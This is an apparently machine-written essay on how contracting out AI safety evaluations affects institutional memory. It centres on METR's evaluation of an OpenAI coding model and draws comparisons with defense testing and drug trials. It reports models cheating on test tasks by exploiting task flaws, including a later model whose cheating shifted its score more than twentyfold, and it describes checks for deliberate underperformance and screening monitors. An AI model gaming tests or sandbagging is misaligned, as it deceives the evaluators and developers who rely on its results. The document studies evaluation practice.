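# Institutional memory when AI safety evaluations are contracted out

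## How contracted safety evaluation works and what it produces

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users. They do much of this testing themselves and give part of it to outsiders. In a contracted evaluation, an outside organization, the evaluator, tests a product under written terms with the organization whose product it is, whether or not the evaluator is paid. The commissioning organization, which requests the test, is usually the developer in AI, a drug company in medicine, and a military program office in defense.

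Contracted safety evaluation of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, is only a few years old. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's outside testing to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023 and describes several forms of it. Some outsiders run their own tests, and others review the methods behind tests the company has already run. Specialists such as biologists try the model on work from their field and report through structured surveys.

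Testers also learn a lot that scores don't record, such as which prompts bring out a model's abilities, which test tasks are faulty, and what a suspicious success looks like. The next model arrives within months, and someone has to judge whether it is more dangerous than the last. One hypothesis is that contracting out evaluations scatters this knowledge and lets it fade, though in-house teams also lose people and mislay records.

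Developers still do most safety evaluation in-house. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes internal teams carrying out both main stages of risk assessment, which are finding out whether a model crosses a danger threshold and checking whether the safeguards work. Outsiders complement those teams without replacing them. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes evaluations that the company ran before release under its safety policy. Most outside testers work without a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that deeper access usually comes through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

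### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. The model is long out of date, but the evaluation is a useful example because METR published a dated log of the work. The headline result was a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long.

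METR first set the scope of the evaluation. It asked whether the model, or successors that OpenAI might build over the next six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could acquire and defend the resources to keep running without human help. It left out misuse, persuasion and the model's alignment. It also left out most of the question of whether a model might sabotage its own developer, which it had covered for GPT-5 three months earlier. METR had found the boundaries of that question harder to draw, and thought a convincing answer might need much closer work with the developer. The public report records this choice and the reason for it, but presumably only the people who took part in the discussions behind it know what was said.

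Government testers settle more of this in advance. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff write and approve their methods, scoring rules and even a draft report before they get access to the model, so that they can start testing immediately. They finalize the prompts and tool settings later because doing so requires access to the model.

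OpenAI gave METR access in stages. On November 4 it provided an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The next day it added a connection that showed the model's reasoning, though without a guarantee that OpenAI would store none of METR's data. It provided another checkpoint on November 7 and told METR on November 11 that this was the final one. On November 12 it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. Everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice, except results that METR attributes to an early checkpoint.

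The runs from before the notice were still useful because METR's staff used an earlier checkpoint's failures to find faulty tasks, and this finding carried over to the final analysis. Late or shifting access has been common. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

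METR's access also included answers to questions about the model. It sent OpenAI a list on November 5 and had replies to the most critical questions five days later. OpenAI stated, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances, noted that it had not verified them, and withheld some details. One item, relevant to how far capabilities might grow in six months, appears in the summary only as confidential information, so a later reader cannot use it even though it exists in writing.

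METR already had a harness, the software that lets a model act on test tasks and records what it does, and 170 tasks with estimates of how long each takes a human, mostly from contractors who had done the work. The harness still needed adapting because OpenAI's interface for this model had no setting for requesting several outputs at once. Each step therefore used more tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure a model's usage. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used, and found that the gain beyond 5 million was modest. A successor can look up both numbers, but would find it harder to look up how to spot that an interface quirk is about to make a model look weak. That skill is a fair example of tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down.

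Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. As alternatives to its usual harness, METR tried OpenAI's Codex software and a simple program with "autocompaction", which condenses the model's working history as it grows. Both seemed to do worse, and with Codex the time horizon fell below an hour. METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, so it treats the comparison as preliminary. It suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work and points out that the simple program had been refined far less than its own harness. Whoever tests the next model would benefit from knowing about discarded approaches like these. Evaluators can't try everything, and UK AISI treats how much effort to spend on each model as an open question that affects whether results from different models are comparable.

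The runs themselves produced transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model did, and scores. To get from scores to a time horizon METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 95% confidence interval for h ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which is wide, and much of the width comes from the choice of tasks.

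The figure also depends partly on staff decisions about individual runs and tasks. METR had another model, GPT-5, screen 385 runs for cheating, which here means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5 flagged 27. Staff read those, decided that 14 were real cheating, and scored the 14 as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Staff also judged seven tasks problematic, some because they assumed tools the model lacked or had ambiguous instructions. Without those tasks the estimate is 3 hours 28 minutes, and if the 14 cheating runs also count as successes, it is around 5 hours 15 minutes.

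METR published all of these figures, so a reader who disagrees with its treatment can use a different one. The distinction between the 14 runs and the other 13 is harder to pass on. METR describes the 14 as unambiguous, but people learn to recognize that by reading many transcripts, and a written rule captures only part of what they learn.

Decisions about how to score cheating have since come to matter much more. When METR (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same type of harness. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours with cheating scored as failure, 71 hours with the cheating runs excluded, and over 270 hours with cheating scored as success. The treatment of cheating thus changed the estimate more than twentyfold, compared with about 40 percent in the 2025 evaluation. METR considers none of the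 three figures a robust measurement. To reach a conclusion about risk, it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

Some of what evaluators learn comes from negative results. In the 2025 case, METR's staff examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning to check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had underperformed on purpose. A screening model flagged seven runs, and the staff read them and dismissed all seven as false alarms. They also gave the model two large programming projects and scored its work by hand. It failed all five attempts at each, though one attempt was a partial success. METR calls its evidence against deliberate underperformance weak. The staff's overall impression that the model was a mild improvement on GPT-5 drew on all of this and on having seen GPT-5 at work.

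OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions alone, and it says that they did. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. The review also shows the evaluator what the developer wants to keep private, but outsiders seldom learn this. In one exception, Sato, a METR employee, listed in an online discussion what had been removed from the published report on another OpenAI model, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning.

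METR published on November 19, fifteen days after it first got access. Once a test window closes, an evaluator can no longer run further experiments on a checkpoint that the developer never released. The evaluator may use its old transcripts only as the contract allows, and under OpenAI's published sample terms, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential.

### Institutional memory

Institutional memory is knowledge that an organization can still use after the people who gained it have moved on. It is held in staff, routines, tools and records, and METR's 2025 evaluation drew on all four. METR's staff knew what cheating looks like, and they routinely read every run that the cheating screen flagged. They used a harness that METR had refined over many earlier evaluations. METR's records included known cases of cheating by other models, and the screen had caught 95 percent of them. METR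 had most of this before OpenAI sent the first checkpoint, which partly explains how it finished in two weeks. METR also reuses earlier results. When it reviewed a risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the evidence included time horizons that it had already estimated for three Claude models.

A published score is only one of the records an evaluation produces. Someone who knows only that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes does not know that METR struck out 14 successes or that seven tasks were suspect, and could not repeat the measurement. Replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the scoring rules and the exact prompts, because small changes in a prompt can shift the result. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult.

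Confidential knowledge may be well documented but can't be shared without permission, while tacit knowledge needs no permission but can be passed on only if the person who has it is still around and has time to show someone else. Contracting out also divides knowledge between the evaluator and the developer. METR knows how it judged the 27 flagged runs and how this model compared with those of other companies. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, what the bug was, and how the model behaves in OpenAI's own offices. A developer that tests its own model holds both parts, though perhaps in teams that rarely talk.

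How much of an evaluation gets written down is partly a matter of choice. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training, and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted. It also explained why it rejected the rest, though rejected advice is usually remembered by the people involved rather than written down.

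### Who tests for whom in December 2026

The arrangements changed quickly in the fall of 2026, when developers began to bring evaluators inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the company's evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for the work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, ideally with access close to an employee's. The access in these pilots is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under scoped rules, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with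 OpenAI* states that its terms do not amount to employee-like access.

| Evaluator | Tests for | Arrangement | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, OpenAI | Employee-like access at Anthropic; embedded pilot at OpenAI | Unpaid; accepts model access and tokens |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Embedded pilot, four months | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |
| SecureBio | Anthropic; also OpenAI in 2025 | Biological risk | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |
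| Accenture's Faculty | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Paid by Anthropic |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Embedded pilot, six weeks from early December | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded pilot | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI and other developers | Tests before and after release | Governmental |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | OpenAI and other developers | Government testing and research with developers | Governmental |

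OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline it. The entries on this general policy therefore do not establish that a particular assessor accepted payment.

METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. Nine date from 2025 and only two from 2026. Over the same period, METR also took on broader exercises that look at a whole company. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The numbers are small, and a handful of organizations hold most of the experience with this work.

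### Two older fields for comparison

AI developers have contracted out safety tests for only a few years, too short a time to show what happens to the knowledge over decades. Defense testing and clinical trials have longer histories.

In American defense procurement, a program office in one of the armed services commissions a weapon or software system from a contractor. Developmental testing is meant to find faults during design, and the contractor does much of it alongside government engineers. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary service members use the system under realistic conditions, and a test agency independent of the program office judges whether it works. For major programs, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress before a senior acquisition official decides whether to begin full-scale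 production. AI evaluation is similar in that the systems are complicated, their software keeps changing, and testers depend on the builder for technical knowledge and often see things they cannot publish. But in defense, the organization that commissions the system is the customer. It specifies in advance what the system must do, and the government can demand repairs, cut the order or cancel it, though it sometimes goes ahead despite a poor report.

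In drug development, the sponsor commissions the trial and is normally the company that hopes to sell the drug. It may hire a contract research organization (CRO) to run the trial or handle parts of it, such as choosing hospitals, monitoring their work, managing the data and doing the statistics. Doctors at the hospitals treat the patients. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether the sponsor may sell the drug. This is closer to AI evaluation in one respect, since the company that commissions the test wants a good result and knows the product better than anyone it hires. But a drug is more stable than an AI model. The pill on sale should be the same as the pill in the trial, whereas OpenAI reported a possible bug in its model two days before METR delivered a draft. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification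 Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding about one version of a language model needs fresh review whenever the developer deploys an update.

The greatest difference is who can refuse the product. A drug regulator can reject it, inspect the trial sites and insist on seeing the underlying data, so sponsors and CROs keep records that a skeptical outsider can follow. A defense buyer has similar leverage. In frontier AI, the developer both commissions the test and decides on the release. METR warned readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation not to treat it as formal oversight that the public could rely on. Businesses can decline to buy an AI tool, but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, they rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to test it properly in their own setting.

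State legislators have begun to make limited changes to how AI systems are evaluated. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verification organizations, which check AI systems against set criteria, but developers don't have to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. None of the enacted American laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe makes a model's release depend on what an evaluator finds.

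## How the commissioning organization loses the ability to judge a test

Since the developer decides whether to release a model, its staff have to decide what to ask the evaluator for, notice if the work is going wrong, and interpret the report. All of this is easier for people who have run similar tests and watched them fail. A company that stops running tests may gradually run out of such people. It would then ask for the wrong things, miss mistakes and accept scores without question, and it might not notice the change, because noticing takes the same skill.

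In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of harness and the scoring of runs in which the model cheated both affected METR's estimate. A manager who had run AI agents on long tasks would want to know about both choices, while someone who had only read reports might treat the headline number as a fixed property of the model.

### Absorptive capacity

Management researchers call the relevant ability absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in, and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. The reader of a safety test report faces much the same problem, though the test informs a release decision rather than a new product.

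Cohen and Levinthal start their argument with individuals, who remember new things by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. They also draw on the psychologist Harry Harlow, who found that problem-solving skill builds up over many practice trials and carries over poorly if practice stops too soon. On this view, a safety manager who attends a briefing on an evaluation learns much less than one who has spent weeks reading transcripts.

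A firm can appoint a gatekeeper, who follows outside work and translates it for colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal think this helps only up to a point. The colleagues need enough background to understand the translation, and a single gatekeeper works badly when a technology is changing quickly and nobody can predict who in the firm will need a given piece of information. An AI developer could easily end up with one person handling relations with outside evaluators and everyone else reading the summary.

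Cohen and Levinthal also doubt that a firm can simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people or paying consultants. Much of what a newcomer needs to know is specific to the firm and often tacit, such as how it does things and who knows what. They cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated. They also quote a defense of AT&T's decision to keep its research arm, Bell Labs, inside the company, on the grounds that researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's own problems. An outside evaluator may know more than the developer about the state of the art in testing, but it will usually know less about the developer's problems.

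In the extreme case, known as "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses its sense of which developments matter, and so sees little reason to start again. Catching up also becomes more expensive, because new knowledge builds on what the firm missed. Frontier AI moves fast enough for this to be a concern. Someone whose hands-on experience ended with METR's November 2025 evaluation would have thought of a model's cheating as requiring only a modest correction to the result. Seven months later, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how the cheating was scored.

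The theory also implies that the loss sometimes won't matter. If anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to absorb that knowledge. Such research matters more when the knowledge is complex or poorly matched to the firm's needs. Contracted evaluations seem to fall in between. The evaluator has studied the developer's own model and can answer questions about it, which makes its findings easier to absorb than a journal article. But a result like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, with three very different estimates and a warning against trusting any of them, is useful only to a reader who can weigh the estimates.

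Cohen and Levinthal's test concerned research spending. They reasoned that if absorptive capacity matters, firms should adjust their spending to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn. This provides evidence about why firms invest in learning, but Cohen and Levinthal did not follow firms that gave up an activity to see what they forgot.

*The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance* (Weigelt, 2009) distinguishes between getting access to a new technology, which an outside supplier can provide, and being able to fit it into the firm's existing processes and profit from it. It found that banks that relied more on outsourcing tended to be worse at integrating the technology and to perform worse in the market. But banks with the weakest technical staff had the most reason to outsource, so some of the association may reflect weaknesses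 they already had. Banks also get daily feedback from customers on whether a service works, whereas a developer that misreads a safety test may get no such feedback for a long time.

### Weapons testing before 2009

American defense testing has a longer history. In the summer of 2007 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, why so many new weapons were doing badly in operational tests. According to the board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), about half of the programs that had completed their initial operational tests since 2000 were not effective, not suitable, or both. A system is effective if it does its job in combat, and suitable if it keeps working in the hands of ordinary troops, who have to maintain and repair it.

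Most of the problems were with suitability, especially reliability. In *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, DiPetto (2008), the deputy director for developmental testing in the Pentagon's acquisition office, told an industry conference that suitability failures ran as high as 80 percent for some types of system. He took the results as a sign of deficiencies in that earlier stage of testing. Late discovery was expensive. Resolving the V-22 aircraft's suitability problems, for example, added five years and over $1 billion to its development.

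Over the previous 15 years, the armed services had cut the staff who did developmental testing, though by very different amounts.

| Service | Change in government test staff | Role of contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Soldiers from 1,836 to 61 and civilians from 5,610 to 3,076, between 1991 and 2007 | Contractor staff rose from 3,072 to 4,599 |
| Navy | Down 10 percent | Government staff kept doing hands-on testing |
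| Air Force | Total test workforce down about 15 percent since 1992, with government staff a shrinking part of it | Contractors' share rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to about 50 percent in 2003 |

Contractors grew from 29 percent of the Army's developmental test workforce to 59 percent. The Army also made government developmental testing optional for each program. The Air Force increasingly let the company building a weapon run and control the tests, and some people there felt that the government was merely renting out its test ranges to manufacturers. The Air Force produced an average of 200 developmental test reports a year in the 1980s, but only about 50 a year from the mid-1990s.

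The board called contracting an excellent way to add to the civilian workforce. But the Army hired and released contractors as the workload changed, while civilians stayed, so the board thought the Army could not maintain its testing experience and institutional knowledge without a core of government civilians.

The report contains signs of decline in each of the jobs a commissioning organization has to do. Some contracts from the late 1990s lacked the clauses the government needed to get the contractor's test data. An experienced tester, who knows what it is like to work without the data, is less likely to make this mistake when specifying a test. So the board wanted testers to help write requests for proposals, choose among bidders and turn the users' needs into contract terms.

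Supervision had weakened too. In 1999 the Pentagon dismantled its central office for developmental testing and moved the remaining functions to a lower level, then lower again in 2002. Generalists often did the oversight that test experts had once done. One major acquisition organization cut its reliability staff from 50 people to 5.

The board concluded that the department had lost lessons from developmental tests and information about how systems had performed. It wanted the government to train and keep enough testers to be a "smart buyer" again, and stressed that they should take part in analysis and reporting. With such staff, a buyer can dispute the seller's interpretation of a test.

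The board found that experience was declining in industry as well as in government, because senior engineers were retiring and earlier downsizing had left too few younger people to replace them. If the same is true of AI, a developer that loses knowledge by contracting out its tests cannot assume that it can later recover that knowledge from someone else.

### Other causes of the failures

The Defense Science Board blamed unsuitable weapons mainly on programs abandoning "reliability growth", rather than on the loss of testers. Reliability growth means testing a system continually from the start of development and fixing each fault as soon as possible. Many programs practiced it from about 1980, and Pentagon data for 1980 to 1988 showed that those programs quadrupled the average time between failures. Most programs dropped it in the mid-to-late 1990s. The board held that no amount of testing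 would compensate for a program's failure to plan for reliability from the start.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reached a similar view in 2007. It traced the problems to poorly defined reliability requirements, requests for proposals and contracts that ignored reliability, and poor tracking of progress during development. Many of these problems arose long before operational testing began.

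Reviews before operational tests usually identified a system's shortcomings, and in most cases the person who certified it as ready knew it might fail. Serious suitability problems still rarely delayed the test, because money was short, upkeep had low priority, and the services were in a hurry to get equipment to troops at war. In these cases the government could judge the system well enough, so better institutional memory would not have helped much.

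The Navy's record does not fit well with the theory that contracting out did the damage. The Navy changed its testing less than the other services did, keeping hands-on government testing and cutting its staff by only a tenth. Yet in 264 operational test events between fiscal year 1999 and May 2007, it found programs suitable only 67.4 percent of the time on average. This figure counts test events, while the department-wide figure of one half counts programs, so comparing the two directly cannot show whether the Navy did better than the other services.

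Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programs kept reliability growth, yet many aircraft still had high rates of failure on reliability and upkeep, so the loss of that practice cannot fully explain the failures either. The board pointed to weak initial requirements, outdated guidance and the closing of reliability offices in some acquisition organizations.

These explanations overlap with the theory, because the commissioning organization needs expertise to write a sound reliability requirement into a contract. The board was unsure whether programs gave up reliability growth because of the acquisition reforms of the 1990s or because the people who understood it had left. If they gave it up because those people had left, the loss of expertise did harm years before anyone ran an operational test, and counting testers would understate the damage. The loss of experienced staff probably contributed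 to the failures, along with tight budgets, new policies and more complicated systems. The board's evidence does not show how much each contributed. It also cannot separate the effects of the staff cuts from those of the shift to contractors, because the two happened together.

Congress responded with the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009, which created a director of developmental testing in the Secretary of Defense's office to review and approve developmental test plans for major programs. The board had asked for a director with similar authority. The department had dismantled the earlier office ten years before and now began to rebuild what it had given up. This was possible partly because operational tests kept producing visible failures, which gave Congress a reason to act.

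### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 the Pentagon made deep cuts to DOT&E. The armed services run operational tests, while DOT&E's staff oversee them and report on what the results mean. This makes the staff a fairly close counterpart to the people at an AI developer who would read an outside evaluator's report.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he did so because an internal review had identified redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).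 The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports the number of authorized civilian positions, not people, in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
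| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained about a quarter of the positions it had lost. Cyber assessment was almost back to its old size, but land warfare had 5 positions, down from 19. An authorized position may also be empty, or filled by someone who has never seen the relevant kind of weapon fail.

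The number of programs under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some of that drop came from removing programs that the Pentagon had canceled or merged. If the office still oversaw 173 programs in January 2026, each civilian position corresponded to about four programs, compared with three before the cuts, so the load was heavier but not drastically so. The remaining staff's complaints were partly about expertise. They told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in areas they did not know well, or both. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps.

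The order also ended the office's contractor support, much of which came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that held the office's central collection of test data. In a letter criticizing the cuts, Senator Warren's office (2026) and other members of Congress quote GAO's finding that staff had trouble overseeing programs for roughly two months because they could not access this data. At the same time, staff had to take over programs from departed colleagues. The office had contracted out part of its institutional memory, and it lost access to that part while also losing the people who might have remembered what it contained. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO asked lawmakers to consider whether the office should have its own repository.

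Less senior staff have also replaced the office's deputy directors, who were senior career executives. GAO credited those executives with keeping the office's work going from one administration and director to the next. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, GAO also found that senior civilians had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programs. Without that standing, an office may fail to get a program's leaders to listen even when it understands a test well.

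There is still little evidence about the consequences of the cuts. The remaining staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their opinion is informed, but their office had just lost most of its civilian positions, and they were describing a risk rather than weapons that had failed. The letter also says that the office went from 126 civilian positions to 30, whereas GAO's table gives a starting figure of 89. Congress had directed the office to report on the effects within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, but Scanlon reported that it had not done so as of May 2026. Weapons take years to develop and test, so any effect on their quality may not be visible for some time.

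The case is limited evidence about the effects of contracting out alone, because the order removed employees and contractors together. It does show how quickly an organization can lose access to what it knows, and that keeping the knowledge with a contractor offers no protection if the contract can end overnight.

### What drug companies keep in-house

Drug companies have more freedom than a government office to choose which work to contract out. Azoulay (2004), in *Capturing Knowledge Within and Across Firm Boundaries*, compared the clinical trials that companies assigned to their own teams with those they gave to contract research organizations. Companies were more likely to keep projects that depended on producing new knowledge and to contract out those that mainly produced data.

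Incentives are one explanation. A contract can reward a contract research organization for work that both sides can count, such as completed patient records. Rewarding someone for noticing an odd pattern and following it up is much harder to write into a contract, but an employer can do it later with a promotion or a better assignment.

The pattern suggests that drug companies consider some kinds of learning worth keeping and can contract out a great deal of work without giving them up. It does not show whether companies that outsourced more later became worse at judging trials. Outsourced and in-house work are also hard to compare directly, because companies send out different kinds of projects from the ones they keep.

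Safety evaluation is hard to divide in this way. Running a model through a fixed set of questions is mostly data production, and a developer could contract it out without losing much understanding. Deciding whether a suspicious transcript shows cheating, or whether a model is underperforming on purpose, is closer to the work that drug companies keep. Developers often most want an independent opinion on these judgments, which are also some of the work they would learn the most from doing. A developer that wants both independence and experience may therefore have to pay an outside evaluator and also do the work itself.

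### Whether this is happening at AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants outside assessments to complement internal work, since internal teams know their own systems and development processes deeply. How well this protects a developer's ability to judge a test depends on what the developer asks the outsiders to do.

When outsiders check a test that a developer has already run, the developer's staff have done the work themselves and may learn from the check. The Forum notes that repeating a test can expose errors in how the original team set it up. Outsiders can also use their own methods to examine a developer's safety claim. The developer still has to produce the evidence for the claim, and a disagreement gives its staff a reason to re-examine that evidence.

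The risk is greater when outsiders supply people or expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum describes developers using outside assessors to design tests in specialized fields and to add capacity during busy periods. It says outside help may be particularly useful in highly specialized or classified areas, where the developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. A developer in this position starts with little of the knowledge it needs to question the results, and it may never acquire that knowledge if it keeps buying the same help for every new model.

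Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a developer had dropped an internal test because an evaluator was running a similar one. Comparing the safety reports on successive models might show that a test had disappeared, but the developer could have dropped it because it had become too easy or been replaced by something better. The companies' published safety policies do not help much either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish sensible adaptation from backsliding. A record of which internal tests a developer had stopped running, and why, would settle the question much better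 than a general statement that outside work is complementary.

Forgetting may be less of a problem in AI than in weapons testing, partly because AI developers constantly test their models in order to improve them. Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms often build absorptive capacity as a byproduct of their ordinary research, and much of what a developer's engineers learn this way also applies to safety testing. People who train coding models know that harnesses have quirks and that models exploit badly written tasks. OpenAI's staff, for example, understood how Codex worked without being taught by METR. Frontier developers also still do most of their safety testing in-house, so their position is very different from the Army's in 2007.

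But commercial testing doesn't exercise every skill that safety testing needs. A product team wants to know how well a model performs when it is trying to help. The team gets less practice at spotting a model that hides what it can do, and almost none at judging whether a set of laboratory instructions would help someone make a weapon. If developers lose the ability to judge tests, they will probably lose it first in these specialized areas.

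Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company preselected. A developer would then depend less on its ability to specify a good test. It would still need people who could interpret the results, because Brundage and colleagues also propose that boards and executives receive the full, unredacted reports, and few directors could work out for themselves why one evaluation produced three incompatible time horizons.

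### In-house memory is fragile too

Keeping tests in-house helps only if the people who run them stay or pass on what they know. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, Digital Market Reports reported that month. Someone in that job learns things that the finished reports do not contain, such as which results the testers argued over and why a particular caveat is there. OpenAI's other staff may well know much of this. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company lost, because that depends on how many people shared the work and what they wrote down.

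A departure like this also affects contracted evaluations. The people who prepare a developer's own safety reports are well placed to read an evaluator's findings and say whether a surprising score matches what the internal team saw. When they leave, the developer may still receive the same outside reports but learn less from them.

Companies can depend less on individuals by having permanent roles responsible for checking the work and keeping track of why decisions were made. The policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed contain few such commitments. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. These scores measure written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

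Defense testing had the same weakness among the government's own employees. The Defense Science Board found that at least two-thirds of the senior civil servants at the military's main test ranges were eligible to retire, and years of downsizing had left too few people to replace them. Government employment had kept these experts in one place for decades but had not ensured that they would have successors.

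An outside evaluator can sometimes make up for turnover at the developer. By the time Robinson left, METR had tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and could compare them with models from other companies. A new head of safety reporting at OpenAI could learn a lot by asking METR's staff what had surprised them, provided the same people still worked there.

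## How an evaluator's know-how builds up and fades

An outside evaluator can make up for turnover at a developer only while it retains its own know-how, which also fades. People leave, skills weaken between projects, and methods that worked on last year's models stop working on newer ones. An evaluator that loses its know-how quickly has to relearn much of its job for each new model, often in the few weeks before a release.

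Much of the time an evaluation takes goes to work that depends on know-how. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a main test of about 1,000 attempts, six for each task, that in theory takes about a day. Staff first adapt their setup on a small, separate set of practice tasks. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review attempts that look like cheating. Experienced staff should do this work faster and better than newcomers.

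### A model of learning and forgetting

Economists who study factories describe the rise and fall of experience with a simple formula:

K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

K(t) is the organization's stock of experience at the start of month t, q(t) is the new work it does that month, and λ is the share of its existing experience that it keeps from one month to the next. For a shipyard, economists measure experience in ships built. If λ is 1, no experience fades, and K is the number of ships the yard has ever built. If λ is below 1, a ship from two years ago counts for less than one from last month.

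Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers infer λ from costs. They assume a learning curve, in which the labor needed for each unit falls as experience grows:

c = aK^(−b)

Here c is the labor hours per unit, and a and b are constants. Each time K doubles, c falls by the same percentage. With monthly records of output and labor, a researcher can calculate K for many values of λ and find the one that best predicts the hours. The method works best when output rises and falls. If a yard slows for half a year and then needs more hours per ship than before, a λ below 1 fits the record better than a λ of 1.

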